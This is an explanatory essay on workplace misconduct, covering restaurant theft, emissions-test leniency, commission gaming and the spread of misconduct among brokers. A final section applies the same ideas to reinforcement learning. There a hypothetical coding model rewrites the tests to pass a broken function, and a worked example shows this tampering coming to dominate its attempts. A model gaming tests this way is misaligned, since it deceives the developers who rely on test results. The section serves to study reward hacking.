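When a bank teller starts opening false accounts after years of honest work, her behavior has changed without any change in who the bank employs. She may have worked out that false accounts now pay. She may have picked up the customs of her branch, or cheated once under pressure and found it easier the next time. What would get her to stop depends on which explanation is right.

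### Calculation, norms and habit

The lying-cost model can include the risk of getting caught. Someone with lying cost *c* forges a contract if

*b* − *qF* > *c*,

where *b* is the commission on the contract, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the amount she would then lose. Suppose the commission is $40 and one forged contract in twenty leads to a penalty of $500. The expected penalty is $25, which leaves a gain of $15, so people with lying costs below $15 forge. If the company doubles its audits, the expected penalty rises to $50, and forging no longer pays even for someone who doesn't mind it at all.

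A local norm changes *c*. A salesperson whose colleagues all forge contracts may come to think that forging is acceptable, or that refusing would seem like a criticism of them. Colleagues can also lower *q* by keeping quiet about one another's forgeries.

Habit also lowers *c* and *q*, but through the person's own past, as in the sales office where forging outlasted the commission.

A company could test for calculation by changing one salesperson's commission and leaving her colleagues' pay alone. If she is calculating, her conduct should change as soon as she learns of the new terms and change back when the old ones return. The company could test for a norm by moving her to an office with the same pay and audits but more honest colleagues. If forging is a habit, long-time forgers should take longer to stop than recent ones. In practice, calculation, norms and habit usually change together,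 because a commission that tempts one salesperson also tempts her colleagues and gives all of them practice.

### Theft in 392 restaurants

The most detailed field evidence on theft comes from American restaurants. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants in five chains. Each restaurant adopted the monitoring program Restaurant Guard between 2010 and 2012. Servers earned a fixed wage, mostly at or below the legal minimum, plus tips of about 15 percent of the bill.

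In the most common theft, a server took a customer's money for a drink, then transferred that drink on the computer to a new table that had ordered the same thing. The restaurant recorded one sale instead of two, and the server kept the difference. Other servers canceled a sale or marked a meal as free after the customer had paid. Restaurant Guard looks for these patterns and sends managers a weekly report that names the servers. It flags only cases too blatant to have an innocent explanation. Losses from those cases came to about $108 a week per restaurant, or a quarter of one percent of sales. Managers believed the true losses were much larger.

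Closer monitoring usually uncovers more theft, but Pierce and colleagues avoided this problem because the vendor also ran the program on records from before the installation, which revealed earlier thefts that no manager had seen. The vendor installed the program on its own schedule, so restaurants still waiting for it could serve as a comparison. Restaurants with $100 more theft a week tended to get the program about a week earlier, so the order was not perfectly random. But when the researchers randomly reassigned the installation dates among restaurants 60 times, at most one or two of these false schedules produced a significant effect on any outcome.

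After the real installations, detected theft fell by about $24 a week, or 22 percent. The drop grew from $7 in the first month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, to $29 in the second and $48 in the third. Habits may have faded slowly, or servers may have taken time to learn about the program. The increase may also reflect a change in the sample, because the researchers could not follow every restaurant for three months.

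Pierce and colleagues then separated selection from behavioral change, as Lazear had done at Safelite. They first compared each restaurant with itself over time, then did the same for each worker.

| Change after monitoring began | Same restaurant | Same worker |
|---|---|---|
| Detected theft per hour worked | −5.3 cents | −5.6 cents |
| Chance of any detected theft in a week | −1.7 points | −1.2 points |
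| Sales per hour worked | +$1.05 | +$2.69 |

If honest people had replaced thieves, theft would have fallen more in the restaurant comparison than in the worker comparison. The amount stolen per hour fell by nearly the same in both, so behavioral change can explain the whole decline. The estimated drop in the chance of any theft was half a percentage point larger in the restaurant comparison, which could reflect some selection, but both estimates are too imprecise for that difference to be strong evidence.

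Sales rose by $2,975 a week per restaurant, far more than detected theft fell. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips. Some of the extra sales may instead be money that servers had been stealing without setting off an alert, and managers may have had more time to improve the service. The restaurants began ranking servers by productivity at the same time, but bartenders, who were not ranked, had similar sales gains.

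### Who left the restaurants

Thieves did become more likely to leave after monitoring began. The researchers labeled a worker a "known thief" if the program found a theft in the records from before the installation, as it did for about a fifth of the staff. In any given week, known thieves were 14 percent more likely to leave than before, while everyone else was about 17 percent less likely to. The gap between the two groups is more reliable than either figure, because both figures depend on how the model adjusts for differences between workplaces.

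Managers do not seem to have fired the thieves, since departures did not jump in the two weeks after a report of theft. Several managers said that training a new server is expensive and that dismissing everyone in the reports would mean replacing much of their staff. Many seem to have announced the program, or let word of it spread, and waited for the stealing to stop. Pierce and colleagues think the thieves who left were probably looking for restaurants where stealing was easier.

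Servers who had stolen within the past two weeks were about 20 percent less likely to leave than others. The income from theft may have made the job worth keeping, and monitoring reduced that income. Attrition worked in the direction expected from the sales example, but its effect was too small to explain much of the fall in theft.

The mix of staff on duty also changed without anyone leaving. Workers with no known thefts gained more than two hours a week, while known thieves' hours stayed the same. The hourly comparison in the table would not show this, because each server's week counts once, however many hours she worked.

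The labels are rough, since many of the other workers may have stolen without setting off an alert. In two chains with 300 of the 392 restaurants, more than 90% of the weekly records date from after the installation, which left little time to identify thieves beforehand. These errors make the two groups look more alike than they were, so the true difference in departures may be larger.

The worker comparison holds lasting differences in honesty constant. The conduct clearly broke a rule, although an alert is strong evidence of theft, not proof. Monitoring raises *q*, the chance of getting caught, and theft fell as the formula predicts. The result may not extend to larger bonuses, which would raise *b* instead. The formula treats the two alike, but people may respond differently to a threat and a temptation. Monitoring also acts on people who already steal, and even if they stop, that does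 not show that an honest server would start if theft paid more.

In the 2013 working paper, Pierce and colleagues concluded that misconduct resulted primarily from managerial policies and not from differences in ethics. The published version, *Cleaning House* (2015), still finds that changed behavior mattered more than turnover, but concludes only that misconduct is "not solely" a matter of individual ethics. The weaker conclusion fits the evidence better, because all of the servers worked for tips but only some stole.

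### Inspectors who work at another garage

A change of employer can reveal more about norms. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, used more than three million vehicle emissions tests from 2003 and 2004 in a northern US state. Private garages ran the tests, and a garage can gain by passing cars that should fail, because customers tend to return to a garage that has passed their car before. A mechanic can do this by temporarily adjusting the engine or by testing a cleaner car in place of the customer's.

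The researchers focused on 1,104 inspectors who worked at more than one garage. They used other inspectors' tests at each garage to estimate how lenient it was, adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and other factors. They then checked whether an inspector passed more cars at the more lenient of his garages.

Inspectors who moved to a more lenient garage became more lenient themselves, but only by about a fifth of the difference between the garages. If the new garage's pass rate was 10 percentage points higher than the old one's, an inspector's own rate rose by about 2 points. The average pass rate was 93 percent, so such a move might take him from failing 8 cars in 100 to failing 6. Pierce and Snyder conclude that inspectors have lasting ethics that limit an employer's influence. Measurement error may also explain part of the limit, because a garage's leniency can be estimated only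 roughly from a small number of tests.

Inspectors who moved to a new garage changed almost at once, following its leniency about as closely in their first month as they did later. Such a quick change fits a new calculation of the incentives, or a norm adopted on arrival, better than a habit built up through repetition. Pierce and Snyder are cautious about ruling out slower effects, since their records cover only two years and do not show when an inspector's first job began.

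Other results also fit more than one explanation. Inspectors adjusted more than three times as much to large garages as to small ones, perhaps because large garages have firmer rules or because more colleagues are watching. Inspectors who did the most tests adjusted least. Pierce and Snyder report a stronger effect in corporate chains than in independent garages, but the difference is not statistically significant. They acknowledge that company policy, coworkers and money could each explain the overall result. On nearly half of the days in their sample, a garage had only one inspector testing cars, so pressure from another inspector working alongside can't be the whole explanation.

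Later work supports the financial explanation but doesn't rule out the others. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages and found that inspections were more lenient where garages faced more competition. A garage with many rivals has more to lose by failing a customer's car.

This study also compares each inspector with himself, but it has the same weakness as other studies of movers, since an inspector may change garages because he has already decided to cheat. Inspectors who worked at two garages during the same period would be a better test, since a decision to cheat would affect their work at both. Pierce and Snyder include these inspectors but do not report their results separately, and the estimate is about the same without them.

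Faking a test to pass a car is illegal, but a high pass rate does not prove that any particular test was faked. In a separate study, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found signs of manipulation in the test results themselves. The number of results dropped sharply at the legal limit, and when the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

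### Salespeople and the end of the quarter

Neither the restaurants nor the garages had changed their pay schemes. Software companies provide evidence on pay because their salespeople often earn a higher commission rate the more they sell in a quarter. In one schedule, from *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), the rate is 5 percent for someone who sells $500,000 of software, 8 percent at $1 million and as much as 25 percent at $8 million.

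Suppose the rate applies to everything she sells that quarter, and she has two deals of $550,000 each. If they close in different quarters, she earns 5 percent of each, or $55,000 in total. If both close in the same quarter, she earns 8 percent of $1.1 million, or $88,000. She could offer the second customer a $50,000 discount to sign early and still earn $84,000. The discount costs her $4,000 in commission and her employer $50,000 in revenue.

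*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) found that salespeople at a leading software company agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them most. The mispricing cost the company 6 to 8 percent of its revenue. The records covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, according to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), a commentary by a former software executive.

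A salesperson's incentive to close a deal changes with her other sales that quarter, while her character stays the same, so a lasting trait is unlikely to explain the timing. A trait could explain the lower prices, because salespeople who often reach the high commission rates may also be the ones who discount freely. Only comparing each salesperson's own deals with one another would rule that out.

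The timing is best understood as calculation, since it follows the commission schedule from quarter to quarter. But a salesperson who gives a discount she is authorized to give has not broken a rule, even if she does it for her own benefit. Pierce and colleagues likewise distinguish stealing from gaming a bonus, which is not clearly corrupt or illegal. Larkin's study therefore shows that a pay scheme can lead employees to act against their employer's interests, but not that it can make them forge or steal.

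A field experiment on bonuses has the same limitation. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce and his colleagues randomly varied whether 294 car dealerships received a sales bonus in advance, to be repaid if they missed their targets, or afterward. The amount at stake was the same. Paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5 percent, which the researchers attribute partly to a stronger incentive to game the scheme. Because the assignment was random, the scheme caused the difference, not which dealerships wanted it. The clearest evidence that a pay scheme can lead the same person to break a rule comes from the laboratory, where the Queensland students lied more in a tournament than on a piece rate.

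### Bankers reminded of their profession

If norms matter, reminding someone of a norm should be able to change their conduct, even when the pay and the risk stay the same. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal tested this in 2014 with 128 employees of a bank. They asked some about their profession and the others about unrelated matters. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times and reported the results, with about $20 at stake per toss. To collect the money, a participant had to report at least as many wins as someone drawn from an earlier trial.

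The bankers who had just been thinking about their profession reported more wins. The others showed no sign of significant cheating. Maréchal told the news site Inverse that this suggests bankers are not particularly dishonest people. Because all the participants were bankers and were randomly assigned their questions, selection into banking cannot explain the difference. The researchers attributed the difference to banking culture.

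They had less success finding out what in that culture was responsible. Bankers reminded of their profession gave more materialistic answers, but they did not describe themselves as more competitive. In a separate test, the reminder did not make bankers expect more cheating from other bankers. The reminder also did not affect employees in core business units, where competitive pay is more common, more strongly than support staff. Employees in the core units did cheat more overall, but the difference could reflect their pay or the kind of people who join those units.

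Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 employees of a bank in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 employees of one in the Middle East. The reminder had no statistically significant effect at either bank. At the Asia-Pacific bank, participants who had not heard of such research reported an average of 5.3 wins after the reminder and 5.2 without it. Both groups reported more wins than a fair coin would produce, so some employees cheated, but thinking about banking did not clearly increase cheating.

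The reminder may not have worked in the Middle East. Rahwan and colleagues checked it with word puzzles that had both banking and ordinary solutions, and the reminded bankers gave hardly more banking answers than the others. Of the 71 people in the reminded group, 47 completed "_ _ock" as "clock" and only two as "stock". The researchers note that stocks may rarely come to mind at a commercial bank, and that the puzzles may have been a poor test. At the Asia-Pacific bank, where the puzzles were suited to commercial banking, the check indicated that the reminder worked, but it still had no clear effect on cheating.

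The new experiments differed from the original in other ways. The stakes were about $14 a toss, and participants knew that the research concerned professional norms, although nobody mentioned honesty. Rahwan and colleagues argue that these differences are unlikely to explain the weaker result. In one of their own tests, concealing the study's purpose did not significantly change how much people cheated.

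Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that banks with a history of misconduct would be less likely to let researchers in, so those that took part may have had healthier cultures. The refusals give this some support. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal also noted that commercial banks differ from the kind of bank they had studied, which did more trading and investment.

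However, the reply defends the original result only for banks like the one first studied, and 128 people at a single bank are a small basis for a claim about banking in general. Jason Collins, in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, considers the result noise. He points out that one could equally ask whether the control questions had made bankers more honest than usual. More broadly, Bartoš, in *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, analyzed 286 statistical results from 99 articles on dishonesty and estimated that few would replicate. The banker experiments are therefore only weak evidence that a professional norm can make people cheat, and the inspectors' quick adjustment to new garages is a better reason to take norms seriously.

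## How much each route explains, and how each feeds the other

The vehicle inspectors who changed garages kept most of their old leniency and adopted only some of their new employer's. Assadi used American stockbrokers' moves between firms to try to separate the broker's contribution to misconduct from the firm's in a similar way.

In the thesis, Assadi traced the careers of two samples of brokers between 1974 and 2013. One contains 4,810 people chosen at random from the 1.3 million who had ever registered as brokers. The other contains 4,854 who were still working in May 2013, at firms with at least nine employees. Misconduct meant losing an arbitration case (a private hearing that replaces a lawsuit), settling with a customer or receiving a penalty from a regulator.

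The model is the usual sum of person effect, firm effect and chance, with a term added for circumstances that change over time:

*yᵢₜ* = *θᵢ* + *ψⱼ* + *βxᵢₜ* + *εᵢₜ*.

Here *yᵢₜ* is the number of cases against broker *i* in year *t*, *θᵢ* is the broker's own effect, and *ψⱼ* is the effect of firm *j*, the broker's employer that year. The term *xᵢₜ* is a set of measured circumstances, such as years in the industry and the size of the firm, *β* is the set of their weights, and *εᵢₜ* is the remainder. The brokers' share of the variance is Cov(*θᵢ*, *yᵢₜ*)/Var(*yᵢₜ*), and the firms' share is Cov(*ψⱼ*, *yᵢₜ*)/Var(*yᵢₜ*).

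| Share of the variance in misconduct | Everyone ever registered | Brokers active in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Firms | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Unexplained | 81% | 89% |

Brokers account for about twice as much of the variance as firms in the first sample and four times as much in the second, though by far the largest part is due to neither. Assadi concludes that misconduct arises more from individual brokers than from their firms, and advises firms and regulators to concentrate on individuals.

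### Rare events and chance

A large unexplained share is normal when the outcome is rare. In the first sample, only 4.4 percent of brokers had any misconduct in their careers, and there were about 0.7 cases per 100 broker-years. Suppose a tenth of brokers have a 5 percent chance of a case each year and the rest have a 0.2 percent chance, which roughly matches that overall rate. The risky tenth would commit almost three quarters of all misconduct. Yet the difference between the two groups would explain only about 3 percent of the variance, because even a risky broker has no case in 19 years out of 20. So a low percentage doesn't mean that differences between people are unimportant.

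Chance also accounts for a good deal of the estimated shares. A regression with a separate effect for each broker fits whatever happened to that broker, including accidents. Even if misconduct were entirely random, *k* separate effects fitted to *n* yearly observations would appear to explain about *k*/*n* of the variance. The first sample has 4,810 brokers, 1,800 firms whose effects Assadi could estimate, and 51,395 observations. Chance alone would therefore make brokers appear to explain about 9.4 percent of the variance and firms about 3.5 percent. In the second sample, the figures are 7.7 and 2.5 percent.

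Subtracting these amounts leaves about 3 percent each for brokers and firms in the first sample, and about 1 percent for brokers and nothing for firms in the second. The correction is rough because it assumes that cases are independent and that chance affects all brokers equally. Assadi's tests reject the hypothesis that there are no lasting differences among brokers or among firms. But the sample contains more brokers than firms, and that alone would produce a gap about as large as the one between 12.6 and 6.7 percent.

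### What stays with a broker

Even a well-measured broker effect would not show that character is responsible. A broker who learned at her first firm to make needless trades for the commission, and kept doing it at three later firms, looks much the same in the data as one who was dishonest from the start. The estimated difference between brokers may therefore reflect an early change in behavior.

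Clients can also follow a broker to a new firm. Gelman and Shoham cite an estimate that roughly 40 percent of client assets move with an adviser. If those clients are easy to deceive or quick to complain, they can raise the adviser's count at every employer. Assadi acknowledges that some groups of clients litigate more than others and that customers may be more likely to bring a claim after losing money.

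The firm effects have a different weakness: they miss anything all firms have in common. Suppose every brokerage firm paid the same commission, and that it doubled each broker's misconduct. Abolishing it would halve the total, but the firm effects would be zero because no firm would differ from another. The pay scheme could therefore cause much of the misconduct even if the firm share is small.

### Honest brokers at rogue firms

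Assadi also found that broker effects and firm effects were negatively correlated, at −0.65 in the first sample and −0.42 in the second. Taken at face value, this means that honest brokers tend to work at rogue firms and dishonest brokers at honest ones. Assadi suggests that these mismatches encourage misconduct, for instance because a rogue broker faces less scrutiny at a respectable firm. However, studies of the whole adviser market find the opposite, that advisers with a history of misconduct tend to work at firms with more of it.

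A negative correlation can appear even when no real differences exist. Suppose all brokers and firms are identical, and every broker averages one case in ten years. A small firm employs nine brokers who have never worked elsewhere and a tenth who came from a large firm. The model has plenty of data on the large firm and correctly rates it as average. By bad luck, the tenth broker had two cases in ten years at the large firm. At the small firm she has one in ten years, which is average.

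The model rates her as worse than average because of her first record, so her improvement at the small firm makes that firm look unusually good. Her nine colleagues also have one case each in ten years, which is a poor record for a firm rated so highly, so the model rates them as worse than average too. If she had been lucky at the large firm instead, the same arithmetic would have made the small firm look bad and its brokers look honest.

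Good and bad luck mostly cancel out when there are many movers, but less so when there are few. Economists call this problem limited-mobility bias and know it best from research on whether highly paid workers join high-paying firms. Andrews, Gill and colleagues (2008), in *High wage workers and low wage firms*, showed that when higher-paid workers really do tend to join higher-paying firms, this type of model underestimates the correlation, and the fewer the movers, the larger the error. Correcting for the bias did not entirely remove the negative correlation in their German data. However, *High Wage Workers Match with High Wage Firms*, which also uses German records, found that the bias was substantial where few workers moved and that the true correlation was clearly positive.

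More than half of the firms in each of Assadi's samples had five or fewer movers. Assadi knew about the bias and repeated the analysis with firms that had more than ten movers, and separately with brokers who had longer records. The correlation stayed negative in both. But misconduct is much harder to work with than wages because it is rare, while every employee has a wage every year. Ten movers who each stay at a firm for five years provide 50 broker-years, with an expected total of about a third of a misconduct case. The firm's estimate then depends on whether a single complaint happened to arise.

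The market-wide studies compare advisers' records with those of the firms that hire them, so they do not need to estimate a separate effect for each firm from its few movers. They also have far more data. Gelman and Shoham's study covers more than 11 million adviser-years, roughly 200 times as many as Assadi's first sample. Matching on misconduct is therefore the more credible finding.

Assadi next added a separate effect for each pairing of a broker with a firm, and these effects explained another 18 percent of the variance in the first sample and 15 percent in the second. By the same rough calculation as before, they would explain about 8 percent by chance alone. The rest could reflect mismatches between brokers and firms, but each pairing also covers a particular period of a broker's career, so its effect will include temporary troubles, such as a market crash that leads several clients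 to complain, or debts that tempt a broker for a few years.

### Colleagues who arrive through a merger

Assadi's model has no separate term for one broker's influence on another. This influence is hard to measure because dishonest people may choose to work together, and people in the same office have the same pay and supervision. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) got around this by studying mergers of financial advisory firms, which gave advisers colleagues they had not chosen.

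Suppose two firms, each with a branch in Atlanta and a branch in Boston, merge and combine their offices in each city. Only the second firm's Atlanta branch has a history of misconduct, so the first firm's Atlanta advisers now work beside offenders, while its Boston advisers do not. Comparing these two groups cancels out any effect the merger had on all of the first firm's advisers.

The researchers measured the new colleagues' misconduct before the merger and the advisers' own misconduct after it. An adviser was 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct if the new colleagues had a history of it. An earlier version, *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015), covers 483 mergers and reports 38 percent. About 1.8 percent of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger, so a 37 percent increase is roughly two thirds of a percentage point.

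An adviser's own record was a much stronger predictor. Among those with a case in the three years before the merger, 15.2 percent had another in the three years after it, compared with 1.65 percent of the others. But some of the earlier cases may have been influenced by earlier colleagues, so the difference may not be due to character alone.

The working paper also tests several other explanations. When the researchers assigned advisers to random branches of the merged firm 5,000 times, none of the assignments produced an effect as large as the real one. The result was about the same when they left out supervisors, which makes it unlikely that lax managers were responsible. It also held when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county. Advisers from both the acquiring and the acquired firm changed by similar amounts, whereas those from the acquired firm should have changed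 most if the acquiring branch's rules were the cause.

The influence seemed stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, although the working paper's estimates of this are only weakly significant. This pattern is easier to explain if advisers learn from one another than if they are responding to office rules. A remaining concern is that a branch with known offenders may attract more attention from lawyers and regulators, who could then uncover more of the misconduct of everyone there.

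Dimmock and Gerken (2018), in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, estimate that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through its influence on colleagues. They add that bad conduct seems to spread more easily than good. If the two spread equally well, moving an offender into an honest office might improve the offender about as much as it harmed the new colleagues.

### When one route sets off the other

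The merger study isolates behavioral change, because the advisers did not choose their new colleagues. In ordinary hiring, an incentive scheme can influence who joins. Suppose a commission attracts forgers to a sales office, and they forge 100 contracts a year. If forgery spreads at the rate Dimmock and Gerken estimate for advisers' misconduct, the existing staff will forge another 59.

If we sort the contracts by who forged them, 100 count toward selection and 59 toward behavioral change. But keeping the newcomers out would have prevented all 159, and stopping only the imitation would have prevented 59. These two effects add up to more than the total, as they did with the interaction term in the earlier accounting, but here the reason is that the change in staff causes the change in conduct.

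The sequence can also begin with behavioral change. A commission tempts some of the existing staff to cheat, honest colleagues leave, and the company replaces them with people who don't mind the cheating. Gelman and Shoham found signs of this among firms as well as individuals. In firms with at least one case of misconduct, the share of honest advisers who left was higher, by about 6 percent of the average share.

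The advisers' records suggest that this second sequence is slow. Suppose a firm has 100 advisers, 90 of them honest. Every year it has one extra case, and it replaces each additional leaver with someone who has a record. At the extra departure rate given earlier, about half a percentage point a year, advisers with records would replace about four honest advisers over ten years.

Because advisers with misconduct records offend more often, the four replacements would add about a tenth of a case a year, or a sixth if their colleagues imitated them. Both figures are much smaller than the one extra case a year that started the process. The loop may be stronger in practice, because colleagues can see misconduct that never reaches a regulator and may leave or imitate it.

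### Why the percentages vary

Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño pooled more than 30 years of research in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* and found both individual and organizational predictors of unethical choices. Assadi's review of this and related work reports that such choices are more common among people who are manipulative, think right and wrong depend on the situation, or believe that outside forces control their lives. They are less common among people with more developed moral reasoning and greater job satisfaction. They are also more common in organizations whose climate encourages self-interest, and less common in those with a strong ethical culture. Classifying causes as individual or organizational does not settle how much selection and behavioral change each contribute.

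Some of these predictors could work through either route. The meta-analysis treats job satisfaction as a trait of the individual, but a harsh sales target could lower it throughout an office, which would be behavioral change. It treats an office's climate as a trait of the organization, but the climate may be selfish because the pay attracted selfish people, which would be selection. The meta-analysis also found that several factors predicted people's behavior better than they predicted people's intentions. It suggests that some misconduct is impulsive rather than calculated, so people may not foresee how they will respond to a scheme when they decide whether to work under it.

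The balance also depends on the setting. Selection could have more effect among the Australian students than at Safelite because switching was easier, and it can have little effect when jobs are scarce or every employer pays the same way. In the restaurants, behavioral change could account for the whole fall in theft, but the comparison covered only the first few months of monitoring, before most of the staff had time to turn over.

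The time span matters because conduct can change at once, while the mix of people changes only as they come and go. On the day a commission begins, the staff are the same people as the day before, so any immediate rise in cheating is behavioral change. At the advisers' usual rate of leaving, only about 16 percent of the original staff would remain after ten years if everyone were equally likely to leave. By then the scheme would have had a chance to influence who filled nearly every post. Two studies of the same company could therefore both be correct if one found that behavioral change explained almost all of the rise in the first three months and the other found that selection explained most of it ten years later.

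## How reinforcement learning changes a policy

Reinforcement learning slightly adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine what text the model produces, after each batch of work. The model makes many different attempts at a task, and training makes some kinds of attempt more common. Although training changes a single set of weights and no staff leave, the arithmetic is close to that of a workforce whose mix of employees is changing.

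### One training step on a coding task

Suppose a language model is asked to repair a function that misreads dates. The folder it works in also contains the tests, and it can edit them. The model makes ten attempts, which differ because it picks each piece of text at random according to probabilities it computes. After each attempt, a grading program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

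Of the ten attempts, seven are honest efforts to repair the function, and three of those pass. One attempt rewrites the tests to accept the faulty function, so it passes too. The other two give up. With four passes, the average reward is 0.4, so each passing attempt is 0.6 above the average and every other attempt is 0.4 below it. The tampering earns as much credit as an honest success because the reward depends only on the test results.

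Training then changes the weights by the policy-gradient update:

*θ′* = *θ* + *η* × (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*rᵢ* − *b*) ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*).

- *x* is the task, and *yᵢ* is attempt number *i* out of *n*, which is ten here.
- *θ* is the set of weights before the step, and *θ′* is the set after it.
- π(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the policy, the probability that the model with weights *θ* writes attempt *yᵢ* when given task *x*.
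- *rᵢ* is the attempt's reward, and *b* is the baseline, here the average reward of 0.4. The difference *rᵢ* − *b* is the attempt's advantage.
- ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the gradient. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the logarithm of the attempt's probability rises as that weight increases.
- *η* is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step.
- Σᵢ adds up the results for all the attempts, and 1/*n* turns the sum into an average.

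An attempt with a positive advantage moves the weights to make that attempt more probable, and one with a negative advantage moves them to make it less probable. The model samples common attempts more often, and using the logarithm of the probability corrects for this. The logarithm's slope is the slope of the probability divided by the probability itself, so a common attempt gets a smaller push each time it appears. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it makes the steps less erratic.

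Reinforcement learning assigns credit to the whole attempt. If an honest repair passes and also contains a pointless comment, the update makes the comment more probable too.

### The link to selection

The connection with selection is easiest to see if the policy is just a table of separate actions. Each action *a* has its own adjustable number *y*(*a*), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

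π(*a*) = exp(*y*(*a*)) / Σ_b exp(*y*(*b*)).

Let *r*(*a*) be the average reward of action *a*, and let *r̄* be the average reward of the whole policy. A variant of the method, the natural policy gradient, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the logits. In the table, it raises each logit at the rate *r*(*a*) − *r̄*. A probability's proportional growth is the rise in its own logit minus the average rise across all actions. That average is zero, because the advantages cancel out, which leaves

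rate of change of π(*a*) = π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *r̄*).

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread in a population. In that setting, strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. π(*a*) is usually the share of individuals who follow strategy *a*, but here it is the probability that a single model takes action *a*.

Economists showed in the 1990s that a single learner can follow this equation. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied a theory of learning from the 1950s in which rewarding people for an action makes them more likely to repeat it. In a simple version, someone who takes action *a* and receives a reward between 0 and 1 moves the probability of *a* that fraction of the way toward 1, and reduces every other probability by the same fraction. On average, action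 *a* then

gains π(*a*) × *r*(*a*) × (1 − π(*a*)) when the person takes it, and

loses π(*a*) × Σ π(*b*) × *r*(*b*), summed over the other actions *b*, when the person takes one of those.

The gain minus the loss is π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *r̄*), which is the replicator equation again. Börgers and Sarin proved that their learning model converges to this equation as time becomes continuous. In a working-paper version, they add that this holds only under certain conditions. Otherwise, there is a second effect called probability matching, in which people tend to choose each action about as often as it pays off instead of settling on the best one.

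*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the ordinary softmax policy gradient instead changes each logit at the rate π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *r̄*). Because of the extra factor π(*a*), the logit of a rare action hardly changes, however high the action's reward.

### How test-tampering takes over

Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 70 percent of the time, tampers with the tests 2 percent of the time and gives up 28 percent of the time. Honest attempts pass half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, while tampering always earns 1 and giving up earns 0. Over a step of finite size, the replicator equation becomes the rule

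new share is proportional to old share × exp(reward/0.25).

The number 0.25 sets the strength of selection, and a smaller number would make selection stronger. Each honest share is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, each tampering share by exp(4), or about 54.6, and each giving-up share by 1. Dividing each result by the total makes the shares add up to 100 percent again.

| | Honest attempts | Tampering | Giving up | Average reward | Functions actually repaired |
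|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 2% | 28% | 0.37 | 35% |
| After one step | 79% | 17% | 4% | 0.56 | 40% |
| After two steps | 39% | 61% | 0.3% | 0.80 | 19% |
| After three steps | 8% | 92% | 0.01% | 0.96 | 4% |

An honest attempt still passes half the time after three steps, and tampering is still the same edit. Only the share of each action has changed, so the whole rise in tampering comes from the first term of the Price equation, which measures the effect of shifting shares.

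Honest attempts become more common at first and then less common. They initially earn more than the average reward of 0.37, but after one step the average rises to 0.56, which is more than they earn. A developer who looked only at the first step would see more honest work, more working functions and a higher reward, and might not worry about the tampering.

Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the language model before reinforcement learning. If the penalty is 0.25 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another), the policy in the row "After one step" has the best net score. Training would then settle at 17 percent tampering instead of continuing to 92 percent.

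#### The ordinary gradient is slower

The extra weighting matters a great deal for a rare action such as tampering. The next table shows how fast each share changes at the start, in percentage points per unit of training time. One step in the previous table corresponds to four units.

| | Advantage | Speed under the natural gradient | Speed under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | +0.13 | +9.10 | +3.92 |
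| Tampering | +0.63 | +1.26 | −0.04 |
| Giving up | −0.37 | −10.36 | −3.88 |

Under the ordinary gradient, tampering at first becomes slightly rarer, even though it earns the highest reward. Its logit rises, but the logit of honest attempts rises about seven times as fast because they are 35 times as common, and the probabilities must add up to one.

The decline is temporary. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove that under ordinary gradient ascent, the share of every option that earns less than the best one eventually shrinks to nothing. Their proof concerns a mixture of policies, but the mathematics is the same for a table of actions with fixed rewards. Tampering therefore still takes over, but later. Once giving up has disappeared, tampering takes about seven times as long to grow from 2 percent to half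 of all attempts as it does under the natural gradient with the same learning rate.

Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when two options are tied for best, the ordinary gradient keeps increasing the ratio of the more common one to the rarer one. The natural gradient would leave the ratio unchanged. A reliable coder has less to gain from tampering because its honest attempts usually pass. If they always passed, they would earn as much as tampering, and under the ordinary gradient they would crowd it out as long as they were more common.

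Hennes and colleagues showed this slowness in a simple game. A player tries to match an opponent's choice of heads or tails, and the opponent plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and then tails. A learner using the ordinary gradient was slow to switch to tails, which it had almost stopped choosing. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, this learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a learner using the exponential rule stayed constant. By the same logic, a model that has nearly stopped tampering would be slow to resume if tampering began to be rewarded late in training.

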